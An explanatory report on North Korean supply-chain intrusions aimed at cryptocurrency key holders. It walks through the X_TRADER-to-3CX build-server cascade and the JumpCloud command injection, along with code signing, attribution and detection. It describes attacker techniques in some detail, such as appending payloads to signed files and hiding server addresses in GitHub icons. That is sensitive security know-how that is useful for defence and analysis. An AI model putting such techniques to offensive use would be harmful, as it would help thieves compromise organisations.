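# North Korean software supply-chain attacks on cryptocurrency key holders, and what they imply for AI developers

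## Key holders, their suppliers and the North Korean groups

North Korea is under international sanctions, and its government runs hacking units that steal cryptocurrency to raise money. According to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis, reported in Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026), suspected North Korean hacks caused more than $13 billion in losses from 2021 through 2026, and the country was behind almost 90% of the industry's losses to hackers in 2026. Most of its intrusions begin with a deceptive message to someone at the target, according to Recorded Future's *Crypto Country* (2023). In some, the hackers first broke into another company or project whose software the target already trusted, then used that access to reach the target.

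The attacks target key holders, which are firms that control the private keys to large cryptocurrency wallets and therefore the funds in them. The best-known key holders are exchanges, where customers buy and sell coins. A key holder's suppliers are the outside companies and open-source projects whose software or services it relies on.

### Keys, signatures and wallets

A cryptocurrency is a public ledger, copied across many computers, that records how much each address holds. To move funds out of an address, someone must publish a transaction digitally signed with the address's private key, a very long secret number. Every computer on the network can check the signature using a matching public number, without learning the private key.

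The signature check is a calculation that confirms the right key signed this exact transaction. It doesn't depend on who held the key or what that person believed they were signing, so whoever can produce valid signatures controls the funds. No bank can reverse a bad transfer, although exchanges can sometimes freeze stolen coins that pass through them if they act fast enough. A thief can copy the key or get its rightful holder to sign the wrong transaction.

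A wallet is the software or device that stores keys and signs transactions with them. Large firms sort their wallets by how exposed the keys are. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes cold wallets as offline storage for long-term holdings, and warm wallets as connected to the internet but better protected than the hot wallets that serve everyday withdrawals. An exchange keeps most of its money in cold wallets and periodically moves some of it to the others. A cold wallet has to sign a transaction each time this happens.

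A hardware wallet is a small device that stores the key on a chip and signs transactions internally, so the key never leaves the device. This protects well against copying. It protects against signing the wrong thing only if the device's own screen shows the transaction in a form its owner can read, and many devices show little more than a string of characters for complicated transactions. Approving a transaction on such a display is called blind signing.

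Firms with a lot to lose also use multisig wallets, which move funds only when a set number of people have signed, say three directors out of five. The extra signatures add safety only to the extent that the signers have separate ways of seeing what they sign. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of taking over each director's machine, the chance of getting at least three of the five is a little over 0.1%. But if all five directors read the proposed transaction on the same supplier's web page and sign without checking it any other way, an attacker with a 5% chance of taking over that page has at least a 5% chance of getting the signatures.

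### What suppliers send, and why customers accept it

A supply-chain compromise is an intrusion that reaches its target through a supplier's tampered software or misused access. It exploits arrangements like automatic app updates, which install new code on a phone without its owner reading or approving it. If an intruder has altered the update at the app's maker, the phone installs it like any other. A cascade occurs when one supply-chain compromise makes a second one possible at another supplier.

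A trusted channel is a route by which a supplier's code, commands or web pages enter a customer's systems without fresh checks. Several ordinary office technologies serve as trusted channels or protect them.

A build system is the set of machines that turn source code, the text programmers write, into the finished software sent to customers, such as a browser update. An intruder who controls those machines can add code to the finished software without it ever appearing in the source code that programmers review.

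Code signing puts a cryptographic mark on a finished program, showing which company issued it and that it has not changed since it was signed. When someone opens a downloaded installer on Windows, the verified publisher's name they see comes from this mark. The mark only reveals changes made after signing, so if malicious code enters the program earlier, the company signs it too.

An identity provider manages a firm's logins and often its staff's devices. It lets an employee sign in once and then open email, payroll and shared files without another password. JumpCloud is an identity provider, and Security Affairs' *Experts believe North Korea behind JumpCloud supply chain attack* describes its service as covering users' identities, devices and applications. Managing devices remotely is the sensitive part, because the provider needs a program on each laptop that carries out its instructions.

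A session token is a temporary credential, issued after login, that lets its holder act without logging in again. For example, it lets someone open their webmail the next day without entering a password. A thief who copies an employee's token while it is still valid can use the account without passing the login checks, including any code sent to a phone.

### The four steps

The attacks differ a great deal in technique, but they follow one sequence.

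1. *A foothold at the supplier.* The attackers gain control of a machine or account there, often by deceiving a single developer.
2. *Use of the trusted channel.* They send code, commands or an altered web page along the route that customers already accept.
3. *Choice of the downstream victim.* The channel may lead to an enormous number of organisations, and the attackers pick the few worth robbing.
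4. *The final privileged act.* Somebody or something with authority over the funds exercises it for the attackers' benefit, for instance by signing a transfer.

At the third step, the hackers can narrow their targets to a tiny share of the supplier's customers. JumpCloud served more than 200,000 organisations, but the company said the intruders affected fewer than five customers and fewer than ten devices, according to Axios' *North Korean hackers linked to U.S. IT firm breach* (2023). (The news site Axios is unrelated to the code package of the same name, which the hackers compromised in 2026.) The phone-software company 3CX had more than 600,000 customers, and MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* reports that the follow-up attacks concentrated on defence and cryptocurrency firms. The hackers presumably limit their targets because each extra infected customer makes detection more likely.

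Defenders can stop the attack at any step, so a key holder that blocks the last step keeps its money even if its supplier has already been compromised.

### Why go through a supplier

North Korea's hackers have moved away from strong defences before. Recorded Future found that from 2015 they likely targeted financial institutions in at least 38 countries. The most famous raid produced $101 million in fraudulent transfers from Bangladesh's central bank, of which $35 million was recovered. The raids drew governments' attention, and banks spent heavily on security. From 2017 the hackers turned to cryptocurrency firms, which were growing fast under light regulation, often with small staffs.

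The bigger key holders have since had reason to strengthen their security as well. The FBI (2024) recommended that companies with access to large quantities of cryptocurrency block every program on their networks except those on an approved list. This is sound advice that stops a great deal of malware, but suppliers are valuable to attackers because their programs are on the list. Staff trained to distrust a stranger's attachment will still install an update from a vendor they have used for years. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) add in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* that firms also trust the volunteer projects whose code is in their own programs, though they may not know it.

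Attacking a supplier also saves effort. One successful break-in "yields a multitude of potential subsequent intrusions", the security firm SentinelOne said in remarks quoted by SecurityWeek. The supplier may be a much easier target than its richest customer, because it has no cryptocurrency of its own to guard and may not think of itself as part of its customers' security.

North Korean hackers kept attacking cryptocurrency firms directly after the JumpCloud intrusion, so Axios's description of it as a departure from such attacks is too strong in hindsight. Inman and Hernandez (2026), in *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering*, investigated a direct attack in which the hackers used a hijacked Telegram account and a fake Zoom call to talk an employee into running malicious commands. Suppliers give the hackers another way into firms that withstand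 direct attacks.

### The groups and their names

News reports often attribute all of these attacks to the "Lazarus Group". The Wilson Center treats that as an umbrella term for several teams in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence service. Security companies try to tell the teams apart, each using its own names. Mandiant, which Google owns, gives a numbered "UNC" label, short for "uncategorised", to a cluster of intrusions that seem to be one actor's work. Microsoft's names for North Korean groups end in "Sleet", and CrowdStrike's end in "CHOLLIMA".

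| Mandiant or Google | Microsoft | CrowdStrike | FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC4736 | Citrine Sleet | GOLDEN CHOLLIMA (before 2026, LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA) | – |
| UNC4899 | Jade Sleet | PRESSURE CHOLLIMA (before 2026, LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA) | TraderTraitor |
| UNC1069 | Sapphire Sleet | STARDUST CHOLLIMA | – |

The evidence for these matches is stronger in some rows than in others. Microsoft publishes the full set of equivalent names for UNC1069. The match between UNC4736 and Citrine Sleet comes from *AppleJeus* (2025), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups. The entry lists both under the name of a malicious trading application they spread. The CrowdStrike names in the top two rows are inferred from malware. CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* (2026) assigns the AppleJeus programs to GOLDEN CHOLLIMA and the malware publicly known as TraderTraitor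 to PRESSURE CHOLLIMA, but it doesn't mention Mandiant's UNC numbers. Microsoft's list still shows the older CrowdStrike name for both groups.

UNC4736 is Mandiant's name for the suspected North Korean group behind the 3CX attack. If it is the same group as GOLDEN CHOLLIMA, it steals smaller sums at a steady pace, which CrowdStrike interprets as a way of securing baseline income for the regime. TraderTraitor goes after very large sums wherever they are. The FBI blames it for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and of more than $6 billion from Binance in October 2026. UNC1069, the group blamed for the 2026 compromise of the Axios package, has been active since at least 2018. According to Inman and Hernandez, it has shifted since at least 2023 from traditional finance towards exchanges, software developers and venture capital funds, and it played a smaller part in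 the 2025 thefts than TraderTraitor did.

### What attribution rests on

Investigators mostly attribute attacks by comparing their traces with those of earlier attacks. Larsen and colleagues tied the Axios compromise to UNC1069 through its backdoor, a program that gives an intruder remote control of a machine. The backdoor was an updated version of one the group had used before, with the same uncommon identifying string in its web traffic and the same temporary folders. The server that controlled it also showed connections from a VPN node that UNC1069 had used in the past. The Hacker News (2023) reported that Mandiant attributed the JumpCloud intrusion after the attackers mistakenly exposed their real IP address. CrowdStrike cites public reporting that links PRESSURE CHOLLIMA, through reused wallets, to further thefts of $52 million to $120 million.

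The stated confidence that these groups are North Korean is high. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* reports that Mandiant assesses "with high confidence" that UNC4736 has a North Korean connection, and Inman and Hernandez state the same level of confidence for UNC1069. TechTarget reported that Mandiant placed UNC4899 inside the Reconnaissance General Bureau, also with high confidence, but said only that the group "likely corresponds" to TraderTraitor. Microsoft doesn't attach confidence levels to individual names, but its policy is to keep a temporary "Storm" number on a group until it has high confidence about the actor's origin or identity.

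The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea without stating how confident the bureau is. It lists dozens of addresses that held the stolen money but doesn't explain how the bureau knows who controls them. The FBI may well have intelligence that no company has, but outsiders have to accept its conclusion on its authority.

It is harder to tell which unit was responsible. CrowdStrike has high confidence that GOLDEN, PRESSURE and the remaining LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA are separate organisations, but it also finds that they share tools and infrastructure, so a sister unit may be using a familiar tool. In the JumpCloud case, for example, SentinelOne linked the attackers' infrastructure to the TraderTraitor campaign, to the 3CX hack and to AppleJeus, which spans two rows of the table. In 2023 CrowdStrike gave the 3CX and JumpCloud attackers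 a single name, as The Record's *3cx supply chain attack began with another supply chain attack* and Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time.

Behaviour after the theft offers some independent support for the division. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers unusually quickly, unlike the AppleJeus group or CryptoCore (another name for UNC1069). The circle of analysts is small, though. MITRE credits both Barnhart and Larsen as contributors to its AppleJeus entry, so agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected analysts would be. The exact unit may not matter much to a firm deciding what to defend against, since CrowdStrike finds that all three of the organisations it separated use supply-chain compromises.

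## Tampering with software builds: X_TRADER and 3CX

In March 2023, hackers delivered malware through signed updates from 3CX, a maker of software for office phone calls. They had altered the program on 3CX's build systems. 3CX hired Mandiant to investigate, and Mandiant traced the break-in to an employee who had installed a tampered copy of X_TRADER, another company's retired trading application. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that Mandiant had never before seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another.

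*Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) assesses with high confidence that attackers still rarely tamper with a vendor's source code or update mechanism. Google's analysts identified only a handful of cases in 2025 and early 2026. Poisoning a public code package usually takes much less planning and money. In a famous case from 2020, Russian hackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, and put a backdoor in its product.

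### A retired program on a live website

X_TRADER was a Trading Technologies program that banks and their clients used to trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. According to the journalist Kim Zetter's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* in Zero Day, the company first announced the program's retirement in September 2018 and retired it in April 2020. Trading Technologies then stopped supporting the program, but people could still download it from the company's website in 2022.

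The hackers broke into Trading Technologies at an unknown date in 2021. In November they signed an altered version of X_TRADER with the company's certificate, and it appeared on the company's website soon afterwards. According to Symantec's *X_Trader Supply Chain Attack Affects Critical Infrastructure Organizations in U.S. and Europe*, the installer placed two malicious files beside the genuine program, which loaded them when it started. These files opened a backdoor called Veiledsignal. Its communications module could run inside the victim's web browser and received commands from an address on Trading Technologies' own website, so its network traffic would have looked like a browser visiting the company's pages.

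Nobody has explained how the hackers got a valid signature. Zetter suggests that they may have copied the SolarWinds technique and used the company's build server, but it would be odd for nobody to notice the server compiling a program that the company had abandoned more than a year earlier. A simpler possibility is that the hackers only needed access to the signing key. The installer was a wrapper around an existing program, so they may not have had to rebuild X_TRADER. MITRE ATT&CK reports that the same certificate signed both the installer and the malicious set-up program inside it.

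The evidence that could settle this may no longer exist. When Trading Technologies retired the software, it "literally turned off everything that was running it", a spokesperson says in Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*. But it didn't revoke the software's signing certificate, which stayed valid for another two and a half years, until October 2022. The company said it had signed no other product with that certificate. It still hadn't revoked the certificate in April 2023, after the attack had become public.

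In February 2022, Google's Threat Analysis Group discovered that North Korean hackers had planted hidden code on the Trading Technologies website to attack visitors' browsers. The analysts apparently didn't realise that the site was also distributing the tampered installer, which stayed there until August.

### From a personal computer to the build servers

The 3CX employee installed X_TRADER on his personal computer in 2022. Neither Mandiant nor Trading Technologies knows why he wanted the program, which was obsolete and needed a Trading Technologies account to work. Veiledsignal gave the hackers full control of the machine. They then stole his 3CX login from it, according to a Mandiant assessment that 3CX published.

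Two days after the infection, the hackers used that login to enter 3CX's network through its VPN, an encrypted connection for remote staff. The login was genuine and, according to Zetter, gave them administrator-level access. They collected more credentials inside the network and moved from machine to machine. They relayed their traffic with a freely available tool, which they renamed to match a component of Microsoft's antivirus software and placed in a Windows system folder. An editor at the security training organisation SANS argued that security tools should have detected some of the malware because it was already known.

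The hackers eventually reached the two servers where 3CX compiled and signed its desktop app, one for Windows and one for macOS. They installed a different backdoor on each. The Windows malware started through a standard system service and ran with the machine's highest privileges.

All confirmed downloads of the tampered X_TRADER took place by 26 July 2022, so the 3CX employee's copy was at least seven months old when the altered 3CX app reached customers. ReversingLabs reported that the security firm Volexity had found signs, in the hackers' servers and on the code-hosting site GitHub, that they had access to 3CX's environment as early as November 2022. If so, 3CX had about four months to find the intruders before any customer received the malware.

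### Why the signature check passed

A build server translates source code into machine code, adds ready-made components called libraries and packs everything together. It then computes a hash of the resulting file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and signs the hash with the company's private key. A customer's computer computes the hash of the file it received and uses the company's public key to check that the signature matches it.

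The hackers added malware to 3CX's app before the company signed it. 3CX's server then computed the hash of the infected app and signed that hash, so the signature was valid when every customer's computer checked it. If the hackers had instead altered the signed app from 3CX's website, its hash would no longer have matched the signed one, and the check would have failed.

The signature check is designed to test whether 3CX issued this exact file, and it correctly showed that 3CX had. The security firm Huntress (2023) examined the app and found 3CX's signature on it, dated 13 March 2023.

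The hackers hid their code in ffmpeg.dll, a compiled copy of FFmpeg, a popular library for handling sound and video. This misled 3CX at first. In its first public alert, on 30 March, 3CX blamed a bundled library, and its chief executive, Nick Galea, wrote of an infected "upstream library". That would have alarmed many other companies, since FFmpeg is widely used. FFmpeg's developers replied that they publish only source code, so the vendor had to be responsible for a compromised compiled file. Mandiant's investigation supported them by finding the intruders on 3CX's build servers. A review of 3CX's source code could easily have missed the tampering, because the hackers controlled the later step of building the software.

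The hackers used a second altered file to exploit a weakness in code signing. Huntress found an encrypted payload inside a graphics library that still had a valid Microsoft signature, even though the hackers had not touched Microsoft's build systems. When Windows computes the hash of a signed file, it leaves out the part that stores the signature, so adding data there doesn't break the signature. MITRE ATT&CK reports that the group used a public tool to add code to signed files this way. The added data can't run by itself, so the hackers used the altered ffmpeg.dll to extract and start it.

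The app then spread through 3CX's normal distribution channels. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that the attack used the legitimate update function, and Huntress found malware in the download on 3CX's official website. A customer who checked the publisher's name and avoided unofficial download sites would still have installed it.

### A delay, then a choice of victims

The malicious code did not contact the hackers for at least a week after installation. Huntress measured a delay of seven days. MITRE ATT&CK describes a random date one to four weeks ahead, which is consistent with Huntress's figure if seven days was the minimum. A company that tried the update on a test machine for a day or two would have seen a working phone app.

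The delay also limited the damage. Huntress dates the first sightings of the malicious updates to 22 March, and security firms exposed the campaign on 29 March. A copy installed on the 22nd would only just have been starting to make outside connections by then, and the GitHub page it needed was offline by the 30th. 3CX said that the vast majority of systems had the files in dormant form and "were in fact never infected". The company made this statement early on, while apologising to customers, but the dates make it plausible. The delay gave less protection to customers who had installed the app earlier in March.

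After the delay, the Windows version fetched one of 16 icon files from GitHub. Each was a working icon with an encrypted web address added at the end. Programmers and their tools connect to GitHub all day, so the request wouldn't have stood out on many corporate networks. The hackers could also switch servers by editing an icon, without sending out another update. Many of the hidden addresses resembled the names of Microsoft services. The Mac version used a fixed address instead of the icons.

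The app then contacted one of those addresses and downloaded a small data collector. Securelist's *Not just an infostealer*, from the security firm Kaspersky, describes the collector as gathering system information and browser history and sending both to the hackers. Browser history is an easy way to learn what someone does for a living. A person who opens an exchange's internal administration pages every morning is a much better target than one who books hotel rooms, and the hackers could presumably tell them apart without connecting to either machine themselves.

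The hackers installed their main backdoor only on selected machines. Kaspersky calls it Gopuram and believes it was the final payload in the attack. It let the hackers read and change files, run programs and load extra modules, one of which could get around Windows' signature check on drivers, the programs that control hardware. Kaspersky found Gopuram on fewer than ten machines and noted the hackers' particular interest in cryptocurrency companies. It had been tracking Gopuram since 2020, when it found the backdoor alongside the AppleJeus malware at a cryptocurrency company in Southeast Asia. Partly because of that overlap, Kaspersky attributed the 3CX campaign to Lazarus with medium to high confidence.

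### How the first warnings were received

Customers' security tools flagged the app before 3CX or the public noticed a problem. SentinelOne (2023) recorded a spike in detections from 22 March, and its product automatically quarantined the app. These were behavioural detections, based on what the program did when it ran, so 3CX's valid signature did not prevent them.

Security tools could detect the malware during its dormant week because it had to unpack itself into memory before it began to wait. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes early detection by the company's own product to the unusual way code was loading into memory. Other products monitored for later steps. The security company Elastic warned that 3CX users might see no alerts for about seven days, and told its customers not to create exceptions for any that appeared.

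Many people assumed the security tools were wrong. Customers posted on 3CX's forum that SentinelOne was removing their phone app, and moderators appeared to treat this as SentinelOne's error and sent them to SentinelOne for help, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. ReversingLabs, in an account of how 3CX later rebuilt its security, reports that 3CX advised users to put the app on their lists of allowed programs, which would have disabled the only protection that was working.

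Palo Alto Networks' security product blocked the 3CX update, and one customer complained that it had "demolished" their call centre, which had gone a day without taking or making a customer call. The firm's researchers needed almost a day to work out why the product had blocked a signed update from a known vendor. Some customers trusted 3CX, overrode the block and installed the app. The firm's account is marketing, and it is vague about what happened to those customers, but it fits with the complaints on 3CX's forum.

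Galea gave two accounts of when 3CX learned of the problem. On 30 March he wrote that someone had reported it to the company the previous evening, according to ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*. He later acknowledged an earlier antivirus warning and, in SC Magazine's *Impact of 3CX supply chain attack still examined as company admits gaps*, explained that 3CX didn't act on it immediately because such warnings were so common. When the company checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, none of them flagged it.

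His explanation is partly reasonable. Security products flag a lot of harmless software, and Palo Alto Networks concedes that thousands of legitimate applications load code in the way that triggered its alert. But the clean VirusTotal scan was weak evidence of safety, because the engines mostly compare files with known malware, and nobody had identified this file as malicious yet. A sudden cluster of behavioural alerts from many customers just after a release deserved more weight than that scan.

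The doubts ended on 29 March, when CrowdStrike published its findings after contacting 3CX. It had seen the app contacting the hackers' servers and, in a small number of cases, a human operator typing commands on a victim's machine. Huntress heard of the problem that morning from a partner who had read about it on Reddit. It chose not to disconnect affected machines from the network automatically, because that might have taken down its clients' phones. Instead, it urged clients to remove the app. 3CX told customers to uninstall the app and use the web version, and prepared a new release with a new certificate.

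### Victims and losses

The published counts measure different things, and none of them is a full list of victims.

| What was counted | Number | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| People who downloaded the tampered X_TRADER | 97 confirmed | Trading Technologies, as told to Zero Day |
| Organisations infected through X_TRADER, apart from 3CX | 4 | Symantec |
| 3CX's customers | more than 600,000 organisations, with 12 million users | 3CX, as reported by Krebs on Security |
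| Reports of the tampered 3CX app among Huntress's clients | 2,783, from about 8,000 machines running 3CX software | Huntress |
| Machines with the Gopuram backdoor | fewer than 10 | Kaspersky, in Securelist |

News coverage relied on the 600,000 figure, which is the size of 3CX's customer base. Nobody has published the number of customers who installed a tampered version, and Mandiant's Charles Carmakal told Zetter that his team didn't know it. Huntress's figures come closest. If each of its reports concerned one machine, about a third of the machines with 3CX software in its data had the malicious app. Huntress serves mainly small and mid-sized businesses, which may not be typical of 3CX's customers. The Gopuram count covers only machines visible to Kaspersky's products, so the true number is probably higher. It would have to be far higher to change the conclusion that the campaign reached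 thousands of machines but pursued only a few of them.

Two of the four organisations where Symantec detected the malware were in the energy sector, one in the United States and one in Europe, and the other two were in financial trading. Symantec thought the motive was probably financial, because X_TRADER's users traded energy futures among other things, but it didn't rule out later espionage against the energy companies. It detected the malware between September and November 2022, when X_TRADER was no longer available on the website, so the organisations most likely downloaded the program by the summer and installed it later. Symantec didn't know whether the hackers had done anything further inside their networks.

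When the campaign came to light, Ben Read, who led Mandiant's espionage analysis, told Zetter that the company hadn't yet observed any "direct monetization", such as stolen cryptocurrency. Later accounts don't report any either. MITRE ATT&CK's entry, revised in October 2025 with contributions from Google's analysts, lists credential theft and follow-up attacks on defence and cryptocurrency organisations, but no stolen funds. Vanderlee and Carrera, writing in July 2026, give a dollar figure for the Bybit theft but not for 3CX.

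The attack was probably exposed before the hackers could take money from the firms they had chosen, though it may have led to a later theft without anyone noticing the link. NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, warned in March 2023 that the hackers were likely to use the information they had collected in future campaigns. A firm that lost funds a year later to someone with a valid password might never have connected the loss with its phone software. If the hackers wanted secrets from the defence companies, they could have stolen them without any money going missing.

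### Was X_TRADER a supplier's product?

Trading Technologies objected to Mandiant calling the first half of the attack a supply-chain attack. Its spokesperson first said "with certainty" that it was not one, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant*, then sent a revised statement without that sentence. In the revised statement, the spokesperson argued that 3CX was neither a vendor nor a customer of Trading Technologies, that the two companies had no business relationship, and that nobody had any reason to download a program retired in 2020.

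The last of these points is doubtful. The spokesperson had also said that the company stopped hosting X_TRADER after early 2020, but within days the company confirmed that 97 people had downloaded the tampered version from its website over almost nine months.

The point about business relationships is stronger, but whether it holds depends on how a software supply-chain attack is defined. The Record's *Mandiant* defines it as an attack that gains access through a trusted third party "already present in the network". X_TRADER doesn't meet this definition, because it was on a personal computer and 3CX didn't use it. Vanderlee and Carrera define the traditional form of the attack as the manipulation of source code or of the means of updating and distributing software. The tampering at Trading Technologies meets that definition regardless of who downloaded the altered software.

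Hackers tampered with Trading Technologies' X_TRADER at its source, so people who installed it because they trusted the company were victims of a supply-chain compromise. 3CX was not a Trading Technologies customer, so Trading Technologies was not its supplier in any ordinary sense. The two attacks still form a cascade, because the tampered X_TRADER software gave the hackers the access they needed to tamper with 3CX's software.

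The distinction affects how much planning to attribute to the hackers. To target 3CX through X_TRADER, they would have had to foresee that someone at a phone-software company would install an obsolete futures-trading program at home. It is far more likely that they were after traders, found a 3CX employee among their victims and recognised the value of his login. They then spent months using that access to carry out a second attack. If so, a cascade can start whenever a victim happens to have access to another company's build system, even if the hackers didn't know in advance which software maker they would reach.

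Even if 3CX had vetted every software supplier, written security terms into every contract and kept a perfect inventory of the programs on its network, it would not have found Trading Technologies, because an employee had installed X_TRADER on a personal computer. For 3CX, the intrusion began like any other theft of a password from a home computer. The company could control whether a login stolen that way was enough to enter its network, and whether an intruder who used one could reach the servers that signed its software.

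## Commands sent through an identity provider: JumpCloud

In June 2023, three months after the 3CX attack came to light, North Korean hackers broke into JumpCloud, an American identity provider. They added a few commands to the company's database, and JumpCloud's genuine software ran them on customers' computers. In the 3CX attack, hackers had instead altered a program and waited for customers to install it.

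### An agent that runs what it receives

JumpCloud's agent is a small program that carries out JumpCloud's instructions on each managed computer. According to JumpCloud's documentation, it can add and delete user accounts, manage access to a Mac's disk encryption and run commands. An IT department with 500 laptops can use a command to install a program on all of them remotely.

As JumpCloud's *Create a Command* explains, an administrator at the customer normally creates a command by logging in to the website, pasting in a script, and choosing which devices should run it and under which user account. The agent on each device regularly contacts JumpCloud's servers, then downloads and runs any waiting commands. On Windows, JumpCloud runs commands under the System account, which has far more power over the machine than an ordinary user.

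The usual defences do little against a malicious command that arrives this way. Firewalls mainly block connections from outside, but the agent opens its connection from inside the customer's network. JumpCloud's networking guide says the agent "does not increase potential attack vectors" because it doesn't listen for outside traffic. That is fair for strangers scanning the internet, but it doesn't account for an intruder on JumpCloud's own servers. Antivirus software might flag an odd script, but JumpCloud recommends adding the agent to antivirus allow lists because its normal work can look suspicious.

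An intruder who controls the command system therefore doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the customer's software. The agent contacts the real JumpCloud, receives the command as usual and runs it. In 2023, evidently no step in this process checked whether anyone at the customer had requested the command.

Hackers can misuse other device-management products in a similar way. In March 2026 a pro-Iranian group reportedly broke into the network of Stryker, an American medical technology firm, and used Microsoft's Intune to wipe thousands of its devices remotely, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The hackers didn't need to compromise Microsoft, because they had access to Stryker's own Intune controls. A week later CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to tighten the settings of such systems.

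### From one engineer to the command database

JumpCloud published its fullest account of the break-in that September, after its investigation ended. The account was written by Bob Phan, the company's chief information security officer. Phan (2023), in *[Security Update] June 20 Incident Details and Remediation*, traces the break-in to spear phishing (sending a deceptive message tailored to a particular person). The table combines his account with more exact times from an earlier statement, Phan (2023), in *[Security Update] Incident Details*.

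| Date in 2023 (UTC) | What the hackers did | What JumpCloud did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June | Got a software engineer to download malicious code to a work computer | – |
| 22 June | Moved to other systems and set up programs to run later | – |
| 23 June, 02:21 | – | Received alerts about the engineer's account, revoked access and replaced the credentials it knew were affected |
| 27 June | Inserted commands for customers' devices into the database | At 15:13, noticed an unauthorised program running; brought in outside investigators and law enforcement |
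| 4 July | – | Rebuilt the last affected system |
| 5 July | – | At 03:35, found the inserted commands; at 23:11, began replacing all customers' administrator API keys |
| 12 July | – | Disclosed an intrusion by state-backed hackers |
| 20 July | – | Named North Korea |

Phan's July statement dated the phishing to 22 June and JumpCloud's discovery of the intrusion to 27 June. News reports from that month repeat those dates. The corrected timeline shows that JumpCloud's security tools raised an alarm four days before the hackers attacked any customer.

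JumpCloud responded to that alarm promptly, but cutting off the engineer's account was not enough. On 22 June the hackers had used the company's container orchestration system, software that starts and schedules programs across many servers, to schedule jobs for later. Revoking a login doesn't necessarily cancel jobs its holder has already scheduled. One of those jobs may have run on 27 June and inserted the commands. The dates fit, though Phan doesn't say so outright. The hackers may also have kept a credential that JumpCloud had missed. Phan lists developers' access to long-lived credentials as a factor in the incident.

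JumpCloud saw the unauthorised program on the day it ran but found no sign that it had affected customers. The company found the commands in the database seven and a half days later. Until then, it was rebuilding its own systems while the hackers had working backdoors in its customers' systems.

Most customers first heard of the matter when JumpCloud replaced all API keys on 5 July. An API key is a secret string that lets a customer's own software give instructions to JumpCloud. Replacing every key at once disrupts any software that relies on the old ones. TechTarget reported that JumpCloud's notice mentioned only an "ongoing incident", not a breach. Phan called the replacement a precaution and said JumpCloud had found no exposed keys. New keys would not have removed malware from an infected computer, so JumpCloud also contacted the affected customers directly.

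According to Phan, the hackers did not alter JumpCloud's source code or any program it released. The malicious part was an instruction that JumpCloud's agent received while running, so a customer who checked the agent's signature, or compared the agent with a clean copy, would have found nothing wrong. With 3CX, by contrast, a perfect check of the program's contents could in principle have revealed the malware.

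To address this weakness, JumpCloud now requires more than one person to approve any access to data that could affect customers' devices. It also said it was working to tie such access to a customer request, a check that was missing in June.

### Four Macs at an American software company

Mandiant investigated the intrusion at one affected customer, an American software company that it didn't name. It found a malicious script that the JumpCloud agent had run on 27 June, the same day the hackers changed the database. Duo's *North Korean Attackers Target Cryptocurrency Via JumpCloud Compromise* reports that the agent's log recorded the instruction to run the script.

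The hackers targeted four of the company's Macs, all running recent versions of macOS. According to The Hacker News, the short script downloaded a backdoor, which the hackers used to install others. One of these collected information about the machine and could load extra modules as needed. Within 24 hours of getting in, the hackers had changed settings files so that macOS would start their programs automatically. They then deleted the files they had used first, leaving less for an investigator to find.

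Mandiant found identifying details of the hackers' programs in the records of the XProtect Behavioral Service, part of Apple's built-in protection, which logs programs that break certain rules. The service didn't stop the intrusion, apparently because it wasn't set up to block such programs.

According to TechTarget, Mandiant saw the hackers target keychains, along with data on executives and the company's internal security staff. A keychain is the encrypted store where a Mac keeps passwords and other secrets, potentially including logins to systems the hackers had not yet reached. The staff data could show which executives can approve a payment or grant access, and which security staff might notice the hackers. Mark Golembiewski, who managed the investigation for Mandiant, told Cybersecurity Dive that his firm had not observed any data theft. The hackers may have run out of time, or they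 may have copied data without leaving a lasting trace.

If JumpCloud's count of fewer than ten devices includes the four Macs, at most five other devices were affected, at no more than three other organisations. JumpCloud got its figures by searching its whole database for commands like the ones it had found, and Phan expressed "extremely high confidence" in the result. The search would find devices that the hackers sent commands to, but not other machines they reached from those devices. Golembiewski said there was no evidence of "cascading compromise", though he also said that Mandiant couldn't see all the victims.

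More than 200,000 organisations used JumpCloud, but only about 5,000 paid for it, according to an Ars Technica report cited in The CyberWire's *JumpCloud*. The difference matters if these figures are used to estimate a customer's odds of being hit. The research firm 6sense ranked JumpCloud 32nd among identity products, with 0.2% of the market, according to Dark Reading.

The way JumpCloud sends commands helps explain why there were so few victims. The sender selects which devices receive each command, so the hackers could choose their victims before sending any malware. The hackers behind the 3CX attack instead infected thousands of machines and then looked for the valuable ones. The JumpCloud hackers may have chosen their victims using the company's records of customers and devices, although nobody has published how they did it.

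### The connections to Pyongyang

Three security companies attributed the intrusion to North Korea. CrowdStrike, which was helping JumpCloud investigate, confirmed JumpCloud's own conclusion. Mandiant had the evidence from the software company. SentinelOne worked from outside, starting with the internet addresses and domain names that JumpCloud had published.

SentinelOne linked one of those addresses to a domain in a recent GitHub alert about TraderTraitor's attempts to trick staff at cryptocurrency and other firms into running malicious code. But it cautioned that another address on JumpCloud's list belonged to a server shared by many unrelated websites, and that similar-looking domain names are weak evidence on their own. It also didn't know whether GitHub's alert had come out of the JumpCloud incident, which would mean the two lists were partly the same evidence.

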